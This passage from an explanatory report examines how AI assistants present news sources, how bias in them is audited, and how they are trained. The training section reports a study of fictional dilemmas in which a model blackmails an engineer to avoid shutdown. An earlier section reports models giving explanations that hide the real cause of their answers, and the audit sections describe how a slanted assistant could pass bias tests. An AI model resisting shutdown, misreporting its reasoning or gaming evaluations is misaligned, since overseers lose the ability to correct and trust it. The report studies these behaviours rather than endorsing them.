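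State-owned media raise the same issue. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found that 35% of answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets. NPR found that, in most cases, AI answers cite such outlets about as often as search engines link to them. But search results list the Russian channel RT separately, while an assistant can blend RT's claims with those of other sources in the same paragraph.

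NewsGuard's extension shows one possible remedy. When ChatGPT cited TASS on Ukrainian border crossings, the extension displayed the agency's trust score of 15 out of 100. Describing TASS as a "Russian state news agency" instead would take up little more room, and users wouldn't have to trust NewsGuard's scoring.

### How often people open the sources

Links are useful mainly to people who open them. In the Reuters Institute survey, 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from AI to the original news source, but only 9% use chatbots for news at all. If everyone in the 4% is also in the 9%, about 44% of chatbot news users say they always or often click through. Both figures are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%.

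People may exaggerate how often they check, though, and studies of behaviour give much lower numbers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed Pew's records of what 900 American adults did online in March 2025. When Google showed an AI Overview, people clicked one of its cited sources on about 1% of visits. The researchers collected the results pages some weeks later and recorded at most three cited links per Overview, so they may have missed some clicks, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

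Chatbot users may check a little more. In a user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking them among the systems tested, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

Page design also affects how people use sources. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of displaying them. Participants clicked through to full texts less than once per round with every design, but continuous browsing of the sources made up about 32% of interactions when they were in a sidebar and 19% when they were in a collapsed panel. An assistant therefore shouldn't make people tap to see anything essential.

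### What fewer visits mean for publishers

In Pew's data, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than for others.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect by having 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up, and hardly anyone noticed. On searches that triggered an Overview, people made 0.38 clicks to outside websites when it was shown, 38% fewer than the 0.61 they made when it was hidden. On other searches, the two groups behaved almost identically. In an August summary, Agarwal and Sen gave the reduction as 39.8%, not far from the 47% gap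 in Pew's data.

The overall loss is smaller, since Overviews appeared on only about 42% of searches. Based on the April figures, 100 searches would lead to 62.2 clicks without Overviews and 52.5 with them, a fall of about 16%. News sites may lose less than this, as long as Google keeps Overviews off breaking stories. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that referrals to premium British publishers fell by 7.1% in the first half of 2025. That figure comes from a publishers' association, which has an interest in showing harm.

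Users aren't necessarily worse off when they click less. Someone who wants to know when the polls close doesn't need to visit a newspaper. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a search engine change that lowered a click-based measure but raised the estimated number of satisfied searches without a click. But Agarwal and Sen's participants were no happier with Google when it showed Overviews, so users don't seem to have gained much from the publishers' loss.

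For publishers, a visit can bring advertising income, a new subscriber or a regular reader. Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026) points out that sites that depend on advertising are the most exposed. Subscriptions or public money give others some protection. Payment for citations would replace part of the income but not the readers. If the neighbourhood site in the rent-cap city closed, the assistant would lose its best source on available flats, and a more detailed source panel would not prevent that.

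Agarwal and Sen suggest making links to sources much more prominent. In their data, Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page. Google chooses where to put them, so the difference might come from the kinds of question people asked rather than the position, but Google could easily test this.

### Whether citations and labels improve judgement

Good disclosure should help people tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, which isn't the same as raising trust. Suppose people believe 70% of accurate answers and 50% of inaccurate ones. If adding links raises those figures to 80% and 60%, people trust the answers more but are no better at telling which ones are accurate.

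Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers that Google's AI Overviews had given to nine questions. Adding references increased trust, and it made no difference whether they were valid or made up. The increase wasn't statistically significant for four of the five policy debates tested, including immigration and gun control, perhaps because people had already made up their minds.

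*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations increased trust. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

Made-up links are now rare, at 1–2% of citations according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). More often, an assistant cites a real page that doesn't support the claim, and users can't detect this without opening the page.

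Li and Aral's experiment suggests that colour-coding an answer by the AI's confidence makes people doubt the whole answer instead of the weak parts. They highlighted low-confidence text in orange and, for some participants, high-confidence text in green. Trust fell in both versions, though less when green was included. Nobody saw green alone, so the experiment doesn't show that expressing high confidence lowers trust. The experiment didn't test giving a reason for doubt, such as "only one outlet has reported this", but that might work better because users would know which claim to doubt and what would settle it.

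Li and Aral also tested Google's explanation of how its AI search works, which mentions "high quality web results". The explanation had no effect on average, but people without a college degree became more willing to share the answers, so a general description of a system can easily end up promoting it.

Warning labels on some items can mislead people about the rest. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that such warnings have modest effects, and that items without a warning gain credibility when others have one. Explaining the labelling policy doesn't remove this effect. If an assistant labelled known partisan sites but missed the Kalamazoo Beacon, the Beacon could look more trustworthy than before.

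Labels can also distract people from the content. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants gave higher trust ratings to comments labelled as human-written than to ones labelled as AI-written. Their familiarity with AI didn't prevent this bias.

### The proposal for "nutrition labels"

IPPR wants AI news to carry standardised "nutrition labels" that show where answers come from and what shapes them. Interface supports the idea and suggests the labels could list the kinds of source behind an answer and let users choose between them.

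Such a label for the rent cap answer might read "two newspapers, one public body, one trade association". It would read the same even if both newspapers had only rewritten the association's statement. Food labels work because a gram of sugar is the same in every product, but a newspaper article may be an investigation or a reprinted press release.

An assistant can misreport what a public service broadcaster said, as the EBU's reviewers often found. So Interface is wrong that including and labelling public service media "guarantees users" trustworthy results.

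A standard label could still be useful if it reported things that matter, such as how many independent original reports the answer relies on, the date of the newest one, and how many sources have an unknown owner. The label is more promising as a way to put pressure on developers than as a guide for readers, because developers might change their products to avoid an embarrassing label even if few users read it. Many American food companies removed trans fats from their recipes around 2006, when they had to start listing them.

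### What to show, and where

Most users will read only the answer, so it should include anything that could change how they understand the news. It can link to the evidence for people who want to check it. Information about how the assistant behaves in general should go in a public log, where journalists and researchers can use it on everyone's behalf.

| Place | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Every answer | Who first reported the main claims; the date of anything that may have changed; the reason for any serious doubt; any stake a source has in the question, or the fact that its owner is unknown |
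| One tap away | The passage supporting each claim; every source's owner and main funding; the searches; pages found but not cited; any use of the user's memory or settings |
| Public log | Rules for choosing sources; dated changes and their measured effects; error rates by language and topic; corrections; commercial deals |

An answer that meets the first requirement can still be short:

> The city's July figures show 12% fewer flats on offer than a year ago. They leave out private lets, according to the neighbourhood site that first obtained them. The landlords' association, which is campaigning to end the cap, says the cap caused the fall. No independent study has tested that yet.

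Listing every outlet's owner in the text would make the news harder to follow. The Digital News Report's lead author told the EBU (2024) that people want AI labels only where they are materially important. The same principle is sensible for ownership. A newspaper's owner matters in a story about that owner's airline, but not usually in one about a flood. The panel that opens with a tap should give the same details for every source, including "owner unknown", to reduce the risk that unmarked sources look approved.

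The panel should show the supporting passage, not just a link. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), interviewees saw a design in which clicking a citation opens an excerpt from the page. A reader could then compare the claim with the evidence in seconds, though the developer would have to check that the excerpt wasn't misleading out of context.

The list of searches and pages should come from the software's own records. If a user asks the assistant why it chose a source, the model will write a plausible reason, which may not be the real one. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and explained their answers without mentioning the pattern. Those models are old, but the software's records are still safer to rely on than a model's account.

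In a typical entry in the public log, the developer might report that it is investigating an update on 3 March that cut the national broadcaster's share of citations from 9% to 2%. The developer could publish its criteria and the effects of each change but keep the exact ranking formula private to avoid helping spammers. Auditors could see the rest under whatever rules govern researchers' access to data.

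### Correcting an answer that many people received

A newspaper can print a correction where its readers will see it, but an assistant's mistake may be spread over thousands of private conversations, each worded differently. Fixing the model helps only people who ask later.

The developer first needs to separate corrections from updates. A dated death toll doesn't need correcting just because the toll has since risen. But if the figure was already wrong on that date, or the answer left out the date, the assistant may have given the user a false belief.

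The developer then has to find the affected answers. This is much easier if the system records which article supported each claim, because the developer can then look up every answer that relied on a story the newspaper has corrected. If the mistake was the assistant's own, the developer would have to search stored conversations for the claim in any wording. Searching people's political questions is intrusive, so software should do it without showing the conversations to staff, and the developer should delete the list of matches afterwards.

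Only serious errors justify a message to users. A misspelt name can go in the log, but if the assistant gives a wrong voting deadline or a false accusation against a candidate, the developer should send a correction to everyone who received it as quickly as possible. Users who get a notice about every small slip will probably start ignoring the notices. They might also assume that the developer has checked every answer it hasn't corrected, so the notice should say how the error was found.

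Direct messages won't be enough to correct a widespread error. Suppose two million people ask when voter registration closes, and 3% of them, or 60,000 people, are misled by an answer that gives too late a date. If the developer still has the conversation and a way to contact the user in 70% of cases, and half of those users open the message in time, 21,000 people get the correction. To reach the other 39,000, the developer would have to put a notice on the assistant's home screen, tell the election authority, and ask news outlets to report the mistake.

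A correction should begin with the correct fact, then say what the assistant got wrong: "Registration closes on 9 October. On 2 October we told you it was 16 October." The correction should appear in the original conversation as well as in a notification, since the user may reread or copy the original answer. If the assistant had attributed the error to a newspaper, the correction should name the newspaper and say that it did not make the error, and the developer should tell the newspaper's editors.

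Developers might prefer to fix errors quietly because an admission could invite lawsuits, but silence carries a legal risk too. Interface describes a ruling by the Frankfurt Regional Court that a company can't dismiss AI misinformation as a mere technical error.

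## How can an assistant's handling of news be checked at scale?

A developer can correct only the errors that someone notices, and users rarely notice that an answer has left something out. Finding these errors takes an audit, a systematic test of a deployed system's outputs against a stated standard. Most audit methods come from research on recommender systems, the software that chooses the next video on YouTube or the order of posts in a feed.

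### Audits of recommender systems

The cheapest method is to create simulated accounts, often called sock puppets. A program watches a set of videos so that the account seems to belong to a conservative, for example, and then records what the site recommends. Haroon and colleagues (2023) did this with 100,000 accounts and found that YouTube recommended videos matching each account's politics, especially to right-leaning accounts. The accounts differed only in what they had watched, so their viewing history must have caused the difference in recommendations. But the program keeps clicking on recommendations, while a person may ignore them or close the page.

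Researchers can instead ask real users to donate their data. Chen and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful views about race or gender. These people usually subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and recommendations seldom led anyone else there. A recommender that leads a simulated account to extreme videos may therefore rarely lead a real person to them. Donated data have limits too, because volunteers may be unusual and their records don't show what they would have watched under a different algorithm.

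Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods. Their programs first replayed real people's YouTube histories, then followed only the recommendations. On average, the recommended videos were less partisan than the ones those people went on to choose.

The strongest evidence about causes comes from experiments run with the platform. When Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept about 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Twitter, compared the reach of politicians' tweets in the two groups. In Canada, the algorithm increased the reach of Conservative politicians' tweets by 167% and that of Liberals' tweets by 43%. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied, but the experiment couldn't show why.

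The company decides whether such an experiment happens and controls its conditions. While researchers were studying Facebook during the 2020 election, Meta made emergency changes to the ordinary feed to reduce misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that these changes could have made the ordinary feed look better than it normally was.

### Why assistants are harder to audit

An auditor of YouTube can label each video once and then count how often the site recommends it. An assistant writes a new answer every time, so someone has to judge each one separately. People also tell assistants about their health, work and families, so they are less willing to donate their conversations than a list of videos they have watched.

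Most researchers avoid these difficulties by sending test questions through an API, the interface that developers use to build products on a model. The API lacks ChatGPT's standing instructions, its memory and some of its tools, all of which shape the answers users get. An API test can therefore find a slant that users never see, or miss one that they do.

A better approach is to run the test inside real accounts, as the Princeton-based Algorithms+Elections Project did in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last four days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed an extension that asked political questions through their own accounts. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT's answers to the same question usually differ by chance alone. Two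 models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which is a very small change. An ordinary audit could easily miss it because answers to Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions, so an average across all users might show almost no slant.

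Some individual answers changed much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. Most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources barely changed. The results are preliminary, and people who let researchers use their ChatGPT accounts may not be typical.

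### OpenAI's test of political bias

Developers can test their models before release and can also examine real conversations, which outsiders can't. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, one prompt refers to "racist border militarization" and another to the country "being invaded".

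A grader, in this case GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five types of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view with charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several legitimate sides
- refusing a political question without a good reason

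OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero either. Models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions, but a test limited to those would have missed the greater bias on charged questions, especially charged liberal ones.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The total includes answers about recipes and computer code, where political bias is unlikely to arise. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the sample.

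OpenAI left web search out of the test, which is a serious gap for news. An assistant could describe both sides fairly in this test and still get most of its news from one side's outlets. The test also began with American English, although OpenAI says early results elsewhere show similar types of bias. An OpenAI model graded other OpenAI models against OpenAI's own idea of objectivity, so anything that idea misses would affect both the answers and the scores.

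OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer scores. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated two weeks before the midterms, refers readers to the 2025 test.

### Anthropic's mirrored prompts

Anthropic's test uses pairs of mirrored prompts, such as a request to defend Democratic healthcare policy and another to defend Republican healthcare policy. It has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, analysis and jokes. A Claude model checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

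Anthropic published these even-handedness scores in November 2025:

| Model | Score | Tested with its standing instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The differences between the top four are too small to mean much. GPT-5 may have been at a disadvantage, because Anthropic tested it without standing instructions, which the company found can noticeably improve a model's score. Llama's low score is harder to dismiss. Llama also refused most often, at 9%, while Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the time and Grok 4 almost never did.

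Newer Claude models score higher on even-handedness. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user, so it reveals little about how the model would report on a budget.

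Three Claude 5.5 models scored 99% on Anthropic's even-handedness test in October, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also tested two Claude models on 36 mirrored pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. That is consistent with Anthropic's result, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm it, because a model that fails 8% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 36.

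Scores this close to 100% can also hide failures concentrated in a few topics. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, about nine pairs each, so a model that failed every pair on immigration and abortion but passed all the others would score 98.7%. Anthropic should therefore publish the results by topic. It should also report which side got the better answer in each failed pair, because ten failures that all favour one party are more worrying than ten that split evenly.

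None of Anthropic's three criteria covers the choice of sources. In a separate test in April, Anthropic measured how often more than 600 questions about the midterms triggered a web search, and found that they did 92% of the time for Opus 4.7 and 95% for Sonnet 4.6. Searching matters because a model that answers from memory may name candidates who have withdrawn. But the test didn't check whether the model made a fair search or picked good pages from the results.

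### What looks slanted to users

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans compare 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the weakest in Google's. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

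This test doesn't depend on a company's definition of bias or on a grader that may share the model's biases. It is particularly informative when Democrats agree that an answer favours Democrats, because they have no obvious motive to exaggerate.

Users may rate an answer as slanted because the facts favour one side. If a party's leader says that crime has doubled and the official count shows a fall, the party's supporters will probably see an accurate answer as hostile. A model trained only to look neutral might leave out the count. Users also can't see what an answer omits, so they could give a high rating to a calm, well-written answer that leaves out an important fact. User ratings work best as a reason to investigate an answer, and people who know the evidence should decide whether it needs to change.

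### Passing one test and failing another

Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, but a year later a newer Grok strongly favoured Republicans in a different test. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes how the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%.

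OpenAI objected that the researchers used the API and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit supports this objection, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate. Requests for voting advice are also rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found them in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude.

Still, a model that leans towards one party in forced choices might also lean that way in which fact it puts first, though the test doesn't show whether this happens. Some of Grok's searches would matter for ordinary news too. Bot Mutiny reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in the results for 23%.

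Every one of these tests has a weakness that a slanted assistant could get past:

| Test | How a slanted assistant could pass |
|---|---|
| Mirrored prompts | Write equally good speeches for both sides, but report the news mainly from one side's outlets |
| OpenAI's five types of bias | Use neutral wording and mention both sides, but search only for evidence that helps one |
| User ratings | Sound calm and leave out facts that readers don't know about |
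| Forced choice | Decline to choose |

The measured failure rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran the test of ChatGPT and three other chatbots that found many citations of state-controlled outlets. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT was under 0.01%. Forum AI counted three kinds of failure in answers about one difficult subject, while OpenAI counted one kind in answers on all subjects. Neither figure is much use to a reader who doesn't know what the auditors counted as a failure and which answers they included.

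### How many answers an auditor needs

In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that volume, even the 0.01% rate in OpenAI's estimate would allow up to 250,000 politically biased answers daily.

The rate among political answers must be higher. Anthropic found that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics during one week before the midterms, and 0.51% were about elections. Suppose ChatGPT's answers divide the same way. If 0.01% of all answers are biased and all of those are political, then 0.17% of political answers are biased, or one in 575. If the biased answers are all about elections, then about one in 50 election answers is biased.

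The overall rate of biased answers can also change when the model doesn't. On Election Day, about 10% of American Claude conversations were political, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If the rate of bias in political answers stayed at one in 575, the overall rate would still rise from 0.01% to 0.017% that day. A developer should therefore publish the rate for political answers as well as the rate for all answers.

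An auditor who checks about 30,000 random answers and finds none biased can conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.01% of answers are biased. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, each random answer would have a 0.9999 chance of being unbiased, and the chance that *n* answers were all unbiased would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. Dividing three by the rate gives a quick estimate of the sample size needed when no biased answers are found. If the auditor finds one, the sample has to be about 47,000 to support the same conclusion.

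But only about 1,725 of the 30,000 answers would be about politics, and about 153 about elections. If the auditor found no bias in those 153, that would show only that less than roughly 2% of election answers are biased. To show that fewer than 0.01% of political answers are biased, the auditor would have to sort through about 520,000 random answers to find 30,000 political ones.

People can't read that many answers, so a grader has to check most of them. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one in every 1,000 fair answers and misses one in five biased ones. In a sample of 30,000 that contains three biased answers, it would flag about 30 fair answers and two or three biased ones. The reported rate of bias would be about ten times too high unless someone read every flagged answer and removed the fair ones. The sample would also have to grow to 37,500 to make up for the biased answers the grader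 misses.

Comparing averages works better than counting violations for detecting a slight slant across many answers, because no single answer may be bad enough to count as a violation. About 1,600 answers from each of two versions of a model would give an auditor an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. A small slant that affects everyone can therefore be easier to detect than a serious one that affects one answer in 10,000.

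### A monitoring programme

One-off studies go out of date when a developer changes the model, its instructions or its search tool. Maxim Lott's site Tracking AI already gives chatbots a political quiz every day, which could reveal a sudden change in a model's stated opinions. But OpenAI argues that multiple-choice quizzes like this one cover little of what people ask in practice.

A programme to check how assistants handle news could start with daily questions. The BBC-based test by Suzgun and colleagues is a useful model. Each day it used 25 new questions per language, and every chatbot answered at the same time. A permanent version should use several outlets in each country, because chatbots differ in their access to the BBC. It should also use more than one model to write the questions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them in this study and also came first, though the researchers took steps to limit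 any advantage.

Twenty-five questions are too few to judge a single day. If accuracy in a language fell from 90% to 80%, auditors would need about 200 questions from before the change and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of confirming the fall. At 25 questions a day, collecting the 200 from after the change takes eight days. During an election or a war, when eight days is too long, auditors should ask more questions each day.

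The daily set should include both factual questions and open questions about causes and policies, and some questions should contain a mistake. It should also cover small contests, because Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help with a decision about judicial races and ballot measures.

Auditors should run mirrored prompts alongside these questions, with web search on and with topics from each country's own politics. For the rent cap, one user might ask for evidence that it is failing and another for evidence that it is working. Auditors would compare the sources and the text of the two answers. They should keep some of the prompts secret, since a developer could train a model, even by accident, to do well on a published set.

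For every answer, the system should save the date, the model version, the searches, and the pages the assistant read and cited. Auditors could then trace a change in the assistant's sources to a particular update. They should report results for each product separately. Xia and colleagues found that Edge's summaries reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. An average across the three browsers would understate Edge's difference and suggest that the other two shared it.

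Human reviewers need to check the graders regularly. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 85% of the time in a similar exercise. This shows the graders are consistent, but they could be making the same mistakes, since they learned from much of the same text. Their disagreement over vague answers also affected some models' scores more than others. When GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, its scores differed most from Claude's for Llama 4, the model with the worst result.

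Auditors can test a grader by hiding answers with a known slant among the ordinary ones. If reviewers from several parties agree that 200 answers are slanted and the grader flags 160 of them, it misses about 20% of slanted answers. The auditors should measure this rate separately for left-wing and right-wing slant, because a grader that misses more of one kind would make a biased assistant look balanced. They should also repeat the test in each language.

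Before each update, the developer should run the whole set of tests on the old and new versions. It needs roughly 600 mirrored pairs for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in even-handedness from 98% to 95%. It should also repeat the tests after release, because the product's search results and instructions can change without a new model.

None of this shows what the assistant tells people whose politics it remembers. To find out, the programme needs a panel of volunteers who regularly run test questions in their own accounts, as the Princeton participants did. Auditors could pay them, choose them to resemble the population, and let them remove personal details before sharing anything. If the panel's results differ from the API results, the auditors should trust the panel more, because its answers come from the product people use.

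### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

Developers can ignore most requests from auditors unless a law gives the auditors some power. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives auditors some power over the largest services. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large".

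The company behind a designated service must assess its systemic risks every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include harm to elections, public debate, and the freedom and pluralism of the media. The company must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

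A risk assessment of an assistant could include the tests described above, but the DSA doesn't specify which tests to use or how even-handed an answer must be. The yearly audit checks whether the company has met its legal duties, so a company could pass with a weak measure of political bias as long as the auditor considered it adequate.

Access to companies' internal data may help more. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request such data from designated services to study systemic risks. They could ask how often an assistant cites each outlet, or how its error rates differ between languages. Conversations would be harder to obtain because of privacy, though a company could let researchers analyse them on a secure system without taking copies away. The Commission has shown some willingness to enforce researchers' rights. In December 2025 it fined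 X €120 million, partly for obstructing their access to public data.

The law applies to some AI answers because of the service they appear in. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023, so their legal duties cover the AI answers they show. X is also designated, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok.

ChatGPT's position is less clear because the Commission was still assessing it in early 2026. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But the strictest duties begin only four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation. The Commission's public list of designated services shows whether ChatGPT has since been added.

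ChatGPT is also hard to classify under the law. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT does this for some questions and answers others from its training. If a designation covered only the search feature, the strictest duties might apply to an answer about the rent cap when ChatGPT looked it up, but not when it answered from its training, even though that information is more likely to be out of date.

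## How can a model be trained to handle news this way?

A developer can write a rule that its assistant should name whoever makes a disputed claim, but the rule won't change what the model writes until someone turns it into training data, a way to score its answers, or an instruction to the model. This step can go wrong in many ways. For example, a model trained carelessly for balance may learn to say as little as possible.

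### From a written rule to a habit

In the rent-cap city, the assistant follows the rule about disputed claims by writing "the landlords' association says the cap caused the fall" instead of "the cap caused the fall". The developer first has to decide which claims the rule covers. It doesn't cover the official count of flats, for example, so the behaviour specification should include examples of claims that need attribution and claims that don't.

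Next the developer needs example answers, and a model can produce most of them. It receives the specification and a question, and writes an answer that follows the rule. The developer then removes the specification and trains the model on the question and answer alone. After enough examples, the model tends to follow the rule without being given the specification.

Examples don't teach a model which of its own answers are bad, so the developer uses a grader, or reward model, which learns from comparisons between answers to predict which one a judge would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one question, the grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method compares each score with the average. If four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.55, so the method pushes the model towards the last two and away from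 the first two, most strongly for the best and the worst. The model learns only from the scores at this stage, so in practice the grader determines which kinds of answers it learns to give.

Finally, the developer writes the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. These are quick to change, which is useful when a government calls a sudden election.

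Researchers outside the companies can now try this whole sequence. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained a model on AI-written documents about a constitution's rules, then on filtered example answers, and then with 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked answers against the constitution. They mixed in maths and coding problems, presumably so that the model wouldn't get worse at them.

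### How Anthropic trains Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes an early version of the company's method for training traits into Claude. Researchers listed the traits they wanted. Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait, wrote several replies to each message, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic then trained a reward model on the rankings. No outside raters took part, though researchers checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour.

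The company considered three simple ways to train Claude to handle politics and rejected them all. Adopting each user's views would be pandering. Holding "middle" views would still give Claude one political outlook. Denying that it has any leanings would make it seem more objective than it is, because a model picks up leanings in training whatever its developer intends. The last objection matters a good deal for news, because users who think an assistant has no leanings have less reason to check what it tells them.

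Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A grader can check this fairly easily, but a model can satisfy it by saying nothing of interest. Anthropic also rewards Claude for explaining different perspectives with nuance, which makes that harder.

The constitution now plays a bigger part in training. Anthropic says Claude uses it to write documents that teach its contents, conversations where it might be relevant, and replies in line with it, and to rank possible replies.

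Explaining a rule to a model may work better than only demonstrating it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best of these datasets and took about 1/28 as much text. In separate tests, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

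Blackmail has little to do with news, so this is only a hint. But if it carries over, an example answer about the rent cap should explain that nobody has tested whether the cap caused the fall, instead of only attributing the claim to the association. The model could then apply the same reasoning to a story about school closures or a failed harvest.

### How OpenAI trains models to reason about rules

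*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI teaches a model the text of its rules and how to reason about them. OpenAI gives a model the relevant rules with each prompt and collects its reasoning and answer. A reward model, also given the rules, filters out the bad examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts, trains the model on the remaining examples, and uses the same reward model for reinforcement learning. The trained model can recall a rule and work out how it applies before answering.

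This should suit questions that contain an assumption. If a user asks why the rent cap is failing, the model could identify "failing" as a judgment in its reasoning and search for how the cap is doing, not only for what has gone wrong. However, OpenAI reported results for safety rules, such as when to refuse to help with a crime. Those cases usually have clearer right answers than a dispute over rents. A model could also cite a fairness rule in its reasoning and still apply it more strictly to one side.

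OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow its specification. Training can lag behind a new version of the document, accidentally teach something that contradicts it, or fail to cover unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The company adds that no single method teaches every kind of behaviour.

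Neither company seems to have published how it trains a model to choose news sources, or how much weight it gives political fairness compared with everything else it rewards in training.

### A reward for treating both sides alike

Suppose a developer wants mirrored prompts to get equally good answers. One user asks for the case for the rent cap and another for the case against. A grader scores the quality of the two answers as *a* and *b*, from 0 to 1, and the reward for the pair is

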